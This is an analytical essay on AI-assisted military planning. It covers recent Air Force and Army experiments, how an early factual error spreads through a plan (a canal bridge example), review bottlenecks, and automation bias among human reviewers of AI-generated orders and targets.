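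Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, but also that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute. The War on the Rocks article reports that experienced operators still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable, but it does not report how many they caught.

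### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force's Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint (MASH) used the three functions from the earlier experiments in sequence. One tool recommended an action, the next matched forces to it, and the third built a COA around them. The tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one battle manager said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the tool they finished five or six such tasks in the same time.

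This design could have shown how often the second and third tools build on a mistake by the first, but the public accounts contain no error rates. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund says the analysis was still under way and the early trends resembled those of the previous experiments.

The operators in MASH also acted as expert evaluators, while developers sat behind them and changed the software in response to their comments. The quantity and quality of the COAs rose markedly in the second week. Working with operators like this is a sensible way to improve software, but it weakens the measurement, because the operators were judging tools they had helped to design, on problems they had been practising for days.

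Another DASH followed in July 2026. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes tools that recommended actions against targets and rapidly generated COAs. This time the rules of engagement changed during the scenario, which is a harder test than a fixed problem. According to Henley in the same article, the laboratory's software measured each run in real time, with and without the companies' tools. The Air Force can therefore compare the two directly, but its account includes neither speeds nor viability scores.

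### A brigade at Fort Polk

The DASH experiments tested decisions that take minutes. A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI tools at Fort Polk to produce complete orders, which take most of a day. Three of its officers report in a Modern War Institute article that the staff wrote three brigade orders in roughly 23 hours each, which left the battalions their standard two-thirds of the available time. The battalions had a full warning order within an hour after the division's order arrived.

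Writing was a small part of those 23 hours. The lead planner dictated the scheme at about the twelfth hour, and the staff had a first draft of the order 30 minutes after he finished. The officers think the most important lesson of the exercise is that people built the courses of action by hand. The tools gave the staff more time for this work, which the officers believe people should do.

The officers may be right, but the exercise could not show how much time the tools saved because no similar brigade planned the same operations without AI. They write that their pace was well above that of most brigade staffs in such training, but they give no figures for other brigades and were assessing their own staff's work.

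Their list of errors is more valuable. The AI output had wrong unit names, invented control measures, phase lines (map lines that units use to report their progress) in the wrong order, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. In the defence of the river bridge, a 60-minute error could lead the commander to expect the reserve tank company in 45 minutes when it will take an hour and three quarters, by which time the enemy is already across.

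The section chiefs caught these errors because they treated every AI draft as unverified. The officers want each type of product to have a named person who validates it. The article doesn't report how many errors there were, how long the section chiefs took to find them, or whether any reached the battalions.

All the listed errors are also ones a careful officer can find by comparing the draft with the division's order or recalculating a time. The list includes no task missing from mission analysis and no false assumption about the enemy. The tools may have made no such mistakes, or they may have made some that nobody noticed. The list can't show which, because it includes only errors that were caught.

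The brigade worked on unclassified systems with a good connection. The officers warn that in war the enemy would try to cut that connection and that many commercial tools could not handle secret material. If a staff had planned its day around a 30-minute draft and lost the tool, it would have to write the order by hand in whatever time was left.

### Faster mission analysis

Two other trials concern mission analysis, the step where errors are most likely to affect everything that follows. In an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College (Small Wars Journal, 2026), a human staff and a team using AI agents did the same mission analysis. The human staff took about five hours. The AI team took two, including one spent setting up the agents, so a second attempt might be faster.

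Small Wars Journal reported that the AI team's problem and mission statements were clearer, more concise and closer to Army doctrine than the human team's. These qualities help readers, but a clear, correctly formatted mission statement can still leave out a task from the division's order. Because each side had only one staff, it is also difficult to separate the effect of the software from the abilities of the people.

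The other figure comes from Thunderforge, a project to give AI planning tools to the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, had awarded the prototype contract to Scale AI. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page advertising an eBook, the company promises to cut strategic and operational planning time by 36 per cent.

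*Media Monitor* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of a Breaking Defense item about the same eBook, gives a narrower version. It says planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality, in tests by an unnamed "leading defense research organization". Control groups would make this a stronger design than the Fort Polk exercise. But the 36 per cent figure is so far the vendor's claim. The Defense Innovation Unit has not publicly confirmed the result, and without the study nobody can check how the testers measured quality.

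The difference between the two versions is large. Suppose mission analysis takes seven of a brigade's 24 planning hours. Cutting it by 36 per cent would save two and a half hours, or about 10 per cent of the total. Cutting all planning time by 36 per cent would save almost nine hours.

Mission analysis seems to be where staffs turn to AI first. A faculty member and a graduate of a joint planning course, writing in War on the Rocks, found from surveys and the vendor's usage data that students used their tool mostly in the early steps, especially mission analysis. The few who kept using it in later steps rated its answers more highly. The two writers suggest that these students may have gotten better results by persisting, but it is equally possible that students who were getting poor answers had stopped using the tool.

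### A flawed plan at the Army War College

Unlike these trials, one staff wargame recorded how long an AI error went unnoticed, though only for a single error. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes the game, which was set in the Pacific and held at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. The organisers had discouraged one team from using AI at the start because of what they had seen in earlier games. The team asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o on a classified network, for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

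The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team built on it and noticed the problem only after 30 minutes of play. Even then, one member defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this to anchoring, in which people stay close to the first answer they see, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent scrutiny.

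The remark about the machine is good evidence of automation bias in at least one person. The half-hour is harder to interpret because Wilcox and Metcalf give no comparable time for a team that wrote its own plan. Such a team might also have overlooked the shortage, although its members would have had to think about where the resources came from. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

Wilcox and Metcalf argue more broadly that generative models, by design, cannot reason about things without precedent. They base this on an exercise on 1 July 2025, in which Army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the AI system, which had seen only the scenario and the students' papers, mentioned Taiwan. One omission by one model is not enough to establish the claim, especially since the students missed Taiwan too. The exercise does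 illustrate how an AI reviewer that works only from a staff's own documents may miss the same things as the staff.

### Errors that survive review, and what happens to the plan

None of these trials counted the errors that remained after people reviewed an AI product. DASH 3 scored the options the tools produced, and the officers at Fort Polk listed the errors they caught, so neither result shows how many bad plans a reviewer would approve.

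This would not be hard to measure. An exercise director could plant 20 known errors in a draft order, give it to a staff and record when the reviewers find each one. If they find 15, a quarter of the errors have survived. The recorded times would also give a measured value for τ in the formula for checking time. Repeating the test with drafts written by officers would show whether fluent AI writing makes errors harder to see. The planted errors would have to include missing tasks and false assumptions as well as misspelled unit names, or the test would overstate how well the staff catches errors.

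There is even less evidence about what happens when a force carries out an AI-assisted plan. Brigades at Fort Polk fight an opposing force after they have planned, but the three officers do not report how those battles went or whether any failure began with an error in an order. The most direct attempt to test results, and one of the oldest, was in 2024, when the US Army researchers who built COA-GPT ran its plans in a military version of the video game StarCraft II and measured the losses on each side. The language models of that time are now far out of date, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

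The outcome of a single battle reveals little about the quality of the plan, because a bad plan can succeed against a weak enemy and a good one can fail through bad luck. A simulation can run the same plan hundreds of times, but it exposes only the errors its designers made possible. For example, a simulation without clouds cannot show that a plan would fail when clouds hide targets from infrared weapons.

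## How one error spreads through a plan

A staff that finds 19 of 20 planted errors may still issue a bad plan, because later steps may build on the one it missed. How hard an error is to find depends partly on its kind. Planning products contain five main kinds:

- Stale or false fact: the staff plots an enemy battery where scouts saw it yesterday, but it has since moved.
- Unstated assumption: the plan works only if the fields stay dry, and nobody has written that down.
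- Broken physical constraint: a fuel truck has to make two trips in the time it needs for one.
- Invented detail: an AI draft gives a task to a company that does not exist.
- Omission: nobody has the job of keeping enemy drones away from the bridge.

The section chiefs at Fort Polk mostly caught errors such as invented details and impossible journeys, which are the easiest to find from a desk. An outdated fact is harder to find because it matches its source, so someone has to notice the date or go and look. When the error is an omission or an unstated assumption, the reviewer has no text to check against a source.

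Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, draws on the work of planners at US Forces Japan, who used language models for a real campaign plan. The models produced orderly, balanced drafts that covered every objective. Denzel argues that this order can hide the fact that nobody has decided which objective matters most. The omission becomes clear only when resources run short and the staff has to give something up.

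### A bridge that cannot carry tanks

An error can also become a different kind of error as it moves through the planning cycle. Suppose the road to the brigade's position on the river crosses a canal on a small bridge. A ten-year-old survey gives the bridge's capacity as 80 tonnes, but a flood has since damaged the bridge, and it can now carry only 30. The brigade's tanks weigh about 65 tonnes each.

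During receipt of mission, an AI tool reads the survey along with hundreds of other documents and enters "80 tonnes" in the route file. The error is still a single number with a date beside it, and one call to the local road authority would correct it. In mission analysis, the engineers use the file to draw a map overlay, which marks the canal road with a green line as fit for tanks but has no room for the number or the date.

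In course of action (COA) development, the staff needs somewhere to keep the tanks that are not at the river. It picks a wood with good cover on the far side of the canal, 45 minutes from the river by the green road. Both the bank defence and the counterattack plan use the wood, and both pass the feasibility test because the staff tests them with the same 45-minute figure.

In the wargame, the enemy breaks through on the second night and the tanks from the wood arrive in time. The staff therefore adds a decision point to the plan: the commander will send the tanks forward from the wood if enemy tanks reach a certain crossroads. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) argues that a decision is the output of a process, so a flaw in an early step can shape the decision even though a person makes it.

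In COA comparison, both plans score well for low losses, partly because help can come so quickly. The counterattack plan depends more heavily on the canal road, but the table has no line for that. At approval, the commander sees an arrow on a map, keeps one tank company in reserve in the wood and accepts a thinner front line in return. The orders then add artillery timings that fit the reserve's arrival, a fuel delivery to the wood, and a task elsewhere for the engineers who might have strengthened the bridge.

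The false fact became an unstated assumption in the overlay, and the finished order now violates a physical constraint. When officers compare the main text with the annexes, everything agrees, because every timing comes from the same entry. To find the error, someone would have to check why the overlay marks the line green. Correcting it also takes far more work by then, because the staff has to find another route or another wood, redo the artillery timings and ask the commander to reconsider the thin front line.

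Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured a similar process in a chain of four AI agents that wrote financial reports. One agent extracted figures from company filings, the next calculated changes and ratios, a third turned these into prose and a fourth reviewed the result. They planted 346 false figures in the first agent's output. A language model auditing the output without access to the filings flagged 72 per cent of them at that stage but only 51 per cent in the final report. A program that compared the numbers with the correct ones flagged 92 per cent at first and 67 per cent in the final report. In the final report, 24 per cent of the false figures got past both checks.

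Some of those may have been dropped from the text. In a separate run with a different model and no checks, 39 per cent of the planted figures were missing from the final report. But a figure can disappear while the conclusion drawn from it remains, as happens with the 80 tonnes.

The biggest fall in detection came when raw figures became calculations, which matches the step from the route file to the overlay. The auditing models also caught false percentages more often than false dollar amounts, because a wrong amount can still be plausible for a large company. In the same way, 80 tonnes is a plausible capacity for a road bridge. The exact rates won't apply to a headquarters, because an engineer there can open the original survey or drive to the canal, but the later agents in the experiment had only the text the previous agent passed on.

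### The reliability of a chain of steps

Suppose each step of the military decision-making process (MDMP) has a probability p of adding no serious error, and the steps fail independently. The chance that all seven go well is p⁷. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also work out how long a chain can be before its chance of success falls to some level s:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

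| Reliability of each step | Sound plan after seven steps | Steps until the chance of success falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 7 |
| 95% | 70% | 14 |
| 99% | 93% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 693 |

Small improvements matter most when reliability is already high. Cutting the error rate per step from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent allows a chain about ten times as long with the same chance of success. To produce a sound plan 95 per cent of the time, a staff needs each of the seven steps to be 99.3 per cent reliable.

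The result depends on what counts as a step. A brigade order may contain 300 separate facts, and if each is 99 per cent reliable, the chance that all are right is only 5 per cent. Most of these mistakes would do little harm, so p should refer only to errors serious enough to spoil the plan.

Sinha and colleagues point out that the formula assumes a constant, independent success rate and no correction of earlier mistakes. Neither assumption holds in a headquarters.

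### Shared premises and later corrections

A staff develops several COAs partly in case one of them is wrong. If three COAs each have an 80 per cent chance of working and fail for unrelated reasons, all three fail only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). But if all three depend on a premise that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, such as the capacity of the canal bridge, the chance that they all fail is just over 10 per cent, even if each still has an 80 per cent chance of working overall. An AI tool that generates 300 COAs from the same route file can't reduce that risk below 10 per cent.

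The formula can be too pessimistic when errors at different steps of a plan are correlated. If the same bad data or tired officers cause mistakes at several steps, those errors fall in fewer plans. At 95 per cent reliability per step, more than 70 per cent of plans may then be sound, but the unsound ones will tend to contain several errors each.

Repetition also makes a shared error more convincing. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in one AI agent's instructions and tracked how many other agents adopted it. When agents were arranged in a chain, the error passed from one to the next. When an agent received the error from several others, the repetition made adoption more likely. If each mention independently has a 30 per cent chance of persuading the recipient, three mentions have a 66 per cent chance. In the brigade, an artillery officer may see the canal road on the engineers'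 overlay, in the movement table and in the fuel plan, even though all three took it from the same entry.

Some later steps expose errors or make them harmless. During the wargame, someone may ask the engineer how the tanks will cross the canal. The commander may choose a plan that doesn't use the bridge. Two mistakes can offset each other, as when a staff overestimates both the distance to the river and the speed of its tanks. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), which covers 500 runs of chains of two or three AI agents, measures recovery from errors as well as their amplification.

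Even a modest chance of repairing errors makes a sound plan more likely. Suppose each step has a 5 per cent chance of spoiling a sound plan, and each step after the first has a 20 per cent chance of repairing an unsound one. The chance of a sound plan after seven steps is then 83 per cent, compared with 70 per cent without repair. In the bridge example, though, the chance of repair would be much higher at the start than at the end.

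When drafting takes little effort, the staff can help expose errors in shared premises by deliberately varying them. Denzel reports that the planners in Japan had language models describe the command's role in several ways. Each description was coherent but broke down at a different point, which convinced the planners that no single description would fit. The brigade could similarly ask for a plan that does not use the canal road. If that plan needs the tanks to start two hours earlier, the staff learns how much depends on the bridge and has a reason to inspect it. Denzel's account comes from one headquarters, and the method works only for premises that somebody thinks to question.

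### How errors build up in language models

Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models could carry out a long but simple task when given the plan. The models received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn they had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Most models completed the first turn almost perfectly. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model in this test had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

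The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the experimenters altered the record of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the worse the models did at the hundredth turn. Larger models had the same weakness. Telling models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier answers from the record helped.

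Models trained to reason before they answer did not show this effect, even when every previous answer in the record was wrong, and they could complete much longer tasks. With at least 80 per cent accuracy, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn and Claude 4 Sonnet added up 432. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake per 10,000 steps. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

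This removes one source of compounding error but doesn't solve the bridge problem. In the test of earlier mistakes, an answer counted as correct if the model added the right number, even when the total was already wrong. Similarly, a model can make no new mistakes in mission analysis or any later step and still send tanks to a bridge that can't hold them.

Dividing a plan among several agents, as a staff divides it among its sections, can add further errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 arrangements with the same tools and computing budget. Agents that worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for those with a central coordinator. In a planning game where each move constrained the next, every multi-agent arrangement did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly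 to the fixed budget, because coordination left less computing for reasoning. A headquarters could buy more computing, but its agents would still have to compress what they know into messages to one another.

The time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the nonprofit evaluator METR updates with new results, defines the 50 per cent horizon as the task length, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software tasks, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

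The brigade's 24 hours of planning contain hundreds of hours of individual work, because a whole staff is working at once. A model's time horizon counts the working time of one person, so a horizon of 24 hours would not cover the whole job. The horizon is also the task length at which half the attempts fail, and no commander would accept an order with those odds.

No one knows how long a task can be if a model has to succeed 99 per cent of the time. METR does not report that figure because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If failures came at a constant rate, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 27 hours would succeed 99 per cent of the time on tasks that take them about 23 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to distrust that sort of calculation, because it found that across 228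 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model that falls short of 99 per cent on half-hour tasks might therefore do little better on two-minute ones.

Failures also cluster in particular tasks. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks close to its time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third of them and failed every time on another third. A staff that runs the same model on a mission analysis three times can therefore get the same omission each time.

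AI agents do worse on messier work than on METR's tasks, most of which are self-contained software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for one type of programming. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks lasting about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI.

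These figures are not directly comparable with METR's, because employees who know a project work faster than the outside experts METR hires to time its tasks. Naam notes that this could explain a tenfold gap, but finds a gap larger than that. Staff work resembles the messier tasks, since officers have to interpret a commander's intent and no program can score the result. The wide range at OpenAI also suggests that a headquarters should measure reliability separately for each staff product, since a tool that extracts deadlines almost perfectly may still be poor at finding implied tasks.

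### From one planning cycle to the next

After an operation, the staff assesses what happened and uses the assessment in its next plan. Suppose the brigade's supply lorries cross the canal bridge on the first day. They weigh only 25 tonnes each, so the bridge holds, and a clerk logs the road as open. When the staff plans the second day, an AI tool finds both the old survey and the new log entry and lists two sources for the route. The error now looks better supported, although no tank has crossed the bridge. Singh and Pawar warn of the same problem in AI systems with a lasting memory, where every later agent that reads a false entry can pass it on, but their experiment did not test this.

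The next cycle can also correct the error. An engineer may inspect the bridge or a lorry driver may report a crack, and the staff can then change the route file. More cycles a day help only if they bring more reports like these.

Suppose each new report from the ground has a 25 per cent chance of exposing the error, so finding it takes four reports on average. A staff that plans once a day and receives one report a day will issue about four plans containing the error over four days. If it speeds up to four cycles a day and gets a new report for each, it will still issue about four bad plans, but it will find the error within a day or so. If it plans four times a day but still gets only one report a day, the error will last about four days and enter about 16 plans. AI tools speed up drafting but not an engineer's drive to the canal, so a headquarters can easily gain planning cycles without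 gaining reports.

People may also stop questioning an entry that has appeared in many plans. If the chance of exposing the error starts at 25 per cent and halves after each cycle in which nothing goes wrong, there is a 58 per cent chance that the staff never finds it, however many plans it makes. The brigade would then learn the bridge's real capacity only when the reserve tried to cross.

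## What happens to human reviewers when output multiplies

AI tools reduce the time it takes to write a plan but help its reviewers much less, so review becomes the bottleneck. One officer with time to ask why the canal road was green could have caught the bridge error before it reached 16 plans.

Suppose a staff needs eight hours to produce an order. Drafting takes 60 per cent of that, or 4.8 hours. Review takes two hours, and briefing the commander and getting a decision take the remaining 1.2. If an AI tool makes drafting ten times faster, drafting falls to 29 minutes and the whole process to about 3.7 hours. The share of time spent on work the tool did not speed up rises from 40 to 87 per cent.

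If drafting takes a share f of the time and becomes s times faster, the total is

T = 8 × (1 − f + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. However large s becomes, T can't fall below 8 × (1 − f), which is 3.2 hours here. Even a tool that drafted instantly would save only another 29 minutes, while halving the review would save an hour. A commander who wants the order sooner will therefore look to shorten the checks next.

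The pressure is worse if the staff uses its new speed to write more drafts. Three drafts take 1.4 hours to write, but reviewing each for two hours brings the total to 8.6 hours, longer than the original process. To finish in 3.7 hours, the staff would have to review each draft in about 21 minutes.

### How much one reviewer can read

In the second DASH experiment, a single tool produced 6,000 options in an hour. Reading them at one minute each would take 100 hours, so the Air Force would need 100 reviewers to keep up with that one tool. If software ranks the options, reviewers can skip most of them, but the ranking then determines which ones anybody checks.

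Targets raise the same problem. A lone approver with a thousand targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each. That may be enough for a target that analysts prepared before the war, if the approver only has to confirm that nothing has changed. For a target that the software proposed that morning, those 86 seconds may be the entire review. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

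*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) illustrates the change in scale by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If an analyst needs four hours to check a target properly, checking the targets from the human-led process would take 400 hours a year, or about ten weeks' work for one person. Checking the AI system's targets would take 200 hours a day, which would require 25 analysts working eight-hour shifts with no days off.

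Headquarters may also have fewer people for this work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier finding that twenty people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Many of those 2,000 presumably gathered and passed on information, so each reviewer's workload has not necessarily grown a hundredfold. But people who copy coordinates from one system to another sometimes notice errors, and a smaller cell loses those accidental checks.

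Even if armed forces hired more reviewers and they judged each of the 50 daily targets correctly, total destruction could still rise. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and Shereshevsky argues that armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. This part of the argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky acknowledges that states might have caused as much destruction without the software.

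### How a queue builds up

A queue forms even when a reviewer can finish ten items an hour and only eight arrive on average, because items come in bunches and some take longer than others. In the simplest model, with random arrivals and one reviewer, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(capacity − arrivals).

| Arrivals per hour | Average time until review is finished | Average number of items waiting or under review |
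|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 99 |

Going from 8 to 9.5 arrivals an hour adds less than a fifth to the work but quadruples the delay. Once arrivals exceed ten an hour, the queue keeps growing. At 12 an hour, the reviewer ends a 12-hour shift with about 24 items left over.

When a reviewer hurries to clear a queue, the shorter delay is easier to see than the extra errors missed. If 9.5 items arrive each hour, the reviewer can cut the delay from two hours to 30 minutes by finishing 11.5 items an hour. The time spent on each item falls from six minutes to 5 minutes 13 seconds, which looks like a small reduction. Suppose τ, the checking time after which 37 per cent of errors remain, is three minutes. The share of errors that get through then rises from 14 to 18 per cent.

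If an AI tool doubles the arrivals to 19 an hour, the reviewer can spend at most 3 minutes 9 seconds on each item and misses 35 per cent of errors. Because the number of items and the share of errors missed have both doubled, four times as many errors reach the next step. The model leaves out fatigue, which would raise the number of missed errors. It also leaves out sorting by urgency, which gets urgent items reviewed sooner but makes the rest wait longer.

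### Patriot and Aegis

A reviewer can refuse to approve an item they haven't checked properly, but automation bias makes them less likely to. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe two forms of this bias in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example when an engineer accepts the figure of 80 tonnes for the bridge. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A staff that relies on an AI tool's task list makes this error if the list leaves out defending the bridge against drones and nobody notices.

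Their military examples are the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, two air-defence systems with similar automation. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar. Depending on the mode, either a person decides whether to fire, or the system fires unless a person stops it.

The Patriot missile defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. In two of them, it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Training emphasised drills over judgment, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. Yet in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person with the power to refuse confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises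 the Pentagon, attributed the incidents to a series of human and machine failures, including displays and procedures that did not suit the mission.

The Navy trained its Aegis crews to rely on their own judgment. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, even when the system could do it alone. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend.

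Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the crew rejected the system's output, while the earlier paper suggests that the crew did not recognise what it showed. These failures need different remedies. Better reasons to trust a correct display would address distrust, but a crew too overloaded to read the display needs fewer things to read.

Two disasters can't show how often reviewers fail, because nobody investigates the many occasions when a crew confirms a correct track. Both involved decisions made in minutes or seconds, while a planning staff usually has longer. But they show that training and default settings affect whether a crew defers to a machine, and that telling people to distrust it can also end in disaster.

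### Experiments on machine advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

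People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. People with a little knowledge of AI therefore seem to trust it more than novices or experts do. Harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft and allowed less time, raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. The design doesn't show how much of that increase came from the time limit.

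In practice rounds, participants correctly identified only 53 per cent of the aircraft on average, hardly better than guessing. It was therefore reasonable for them to change their answers to match those of a system that had supposedly passed extensive tests.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 young people with some university education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

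The result suggests that future officers resist bad advice better than other people their age, but it can't show that military training is the reason. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT and similar tools became widespread, and the cadets knew more about AI. The cadets switched almost twice as often when they heard that the source of the advice had been extensively tested.

The experiment also recorded both groups as rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which probably exaggerates their distrust. It counted advice as followed only if the person switched answers. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. A cadet who kept that answer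 would count as having rejected the advice.

Evidence from serving personnel also suggests that reviewers do not automatically defer to algorithms. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, but more detailed information closed the gap.

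This seriously challenges the claim that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. But the comparison measures people's willingness to approve a strike, and a reviewer who distrusts machines in general can still miss a particular target that is wrong. The extra detail made participants trust the machine as much as a human source, but that helps only if the detail is accurate and they can check it.

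Reports from Gaza describe much less caution. CIGI's *AI at War* repeats a finding by two news outlets that Israeli personnel often approved targets from the Lavender system in under 20 seconds, despite a reported error rate of 10 per cent. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reports that operators had only seconds are probably wrong, and attribute the system's use to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. If they are right, commanders made the main decision to accept errors before any reviewer saw a target.

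Officers also express caution about AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and found that they trusted AI more when it was precise, under some human control, and subject to international oversight. However, the survey measured attitudes, and people with sensible views about oversight can still approve a bad plan when they are tired.

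None of these experiments varied how many items each person had to review, although that number grows when output multiplies. A reviewer might question recommendations early in the day but, after seeing hundreds, start approving them without reading them.

Better tools could make this more likely. A 2016 research review cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found that people with consistently accurate aids made more automation-bias errors than people whose aids varied in accuracy. While testing Autopilot in 2016, Tesla's then president drove past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

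Suppose a tool gets ten drafts in every hundred wrong and a wary reviewer catches eight of them, so two get through. A better tool gets only one in a hundred wrong, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches only 30 per cent of its errors. The number of bad drafts that get through falls from two per hundred to 0.7. But if the headquarters also produces ten times as many drafts, seven bad ones get through in the time that two did before.

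### Checking a draft and building one

The War on the Rocks article on headquarters staffing argues that reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed is a fundamentally different mental task from building it. In the canal bridge example, an officer who plans the tanks' route from scratch has to choose a road, which raises the question of whether its bridges can carry a tank. That question may never come up for an officer who receives a finished overlay with the route already chosen and marked in green.

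An officer who writes a plan also remembers which options they rejected and which facts they were unsure of, so they can answer at once when the commander asks what could go wrong. A reviewer of an AI draft has to work out the weak points from the text, which may describe a guess as fluently as a fact. Clumsy or half-finished paragraphs in a human draft often show where the writer ran out of time or knowledge, but AI drafts tend to look equally finished throughout.

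Some products are quicker to check than to write. An officer can check a timetable for two convoys on the same road much faster than they could write it. Finding an implied task that the draft leaves out takes longer, because the reviewer has to analyse the division's order again. If mission analysis takes a staff five hours and a check thorough enough to find missing tasks takes four, even an instant draft saves only one hour, so a staff that reports saving four has probably skipped that check.

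*The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments* (Galetta, De Simone and Franco, 2026) concludes from 388 documents that AI moves people from deliberating to validating options that machines produce. Sorting the documents by theme, as the paper does, shows how widely writers discuss this change but not how far it has gone in any headquarters.

Reviewers who can't tell whether a draft is right should say so, but AI advice may discourage them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. When a headquarters officer signs an order despite such doubts, the signature looks like approval, and the next reader has less reason to check the order.

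### How planning skills fade

Officers who review AI drafts today learned to plan by writing orders themselves. They know that a tank column is slower at night, so a travel time that is too short for a night march looks wrong to them before they can explain why. If captains stop writing movement tables, the majors of the 2030s may have to check them without that experience.

As automation made flying safer, pilots had fewer occasions to take control in difficult conditions. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that this may weaken pilots' skills for the moments when they need them most. Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation, but also a study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

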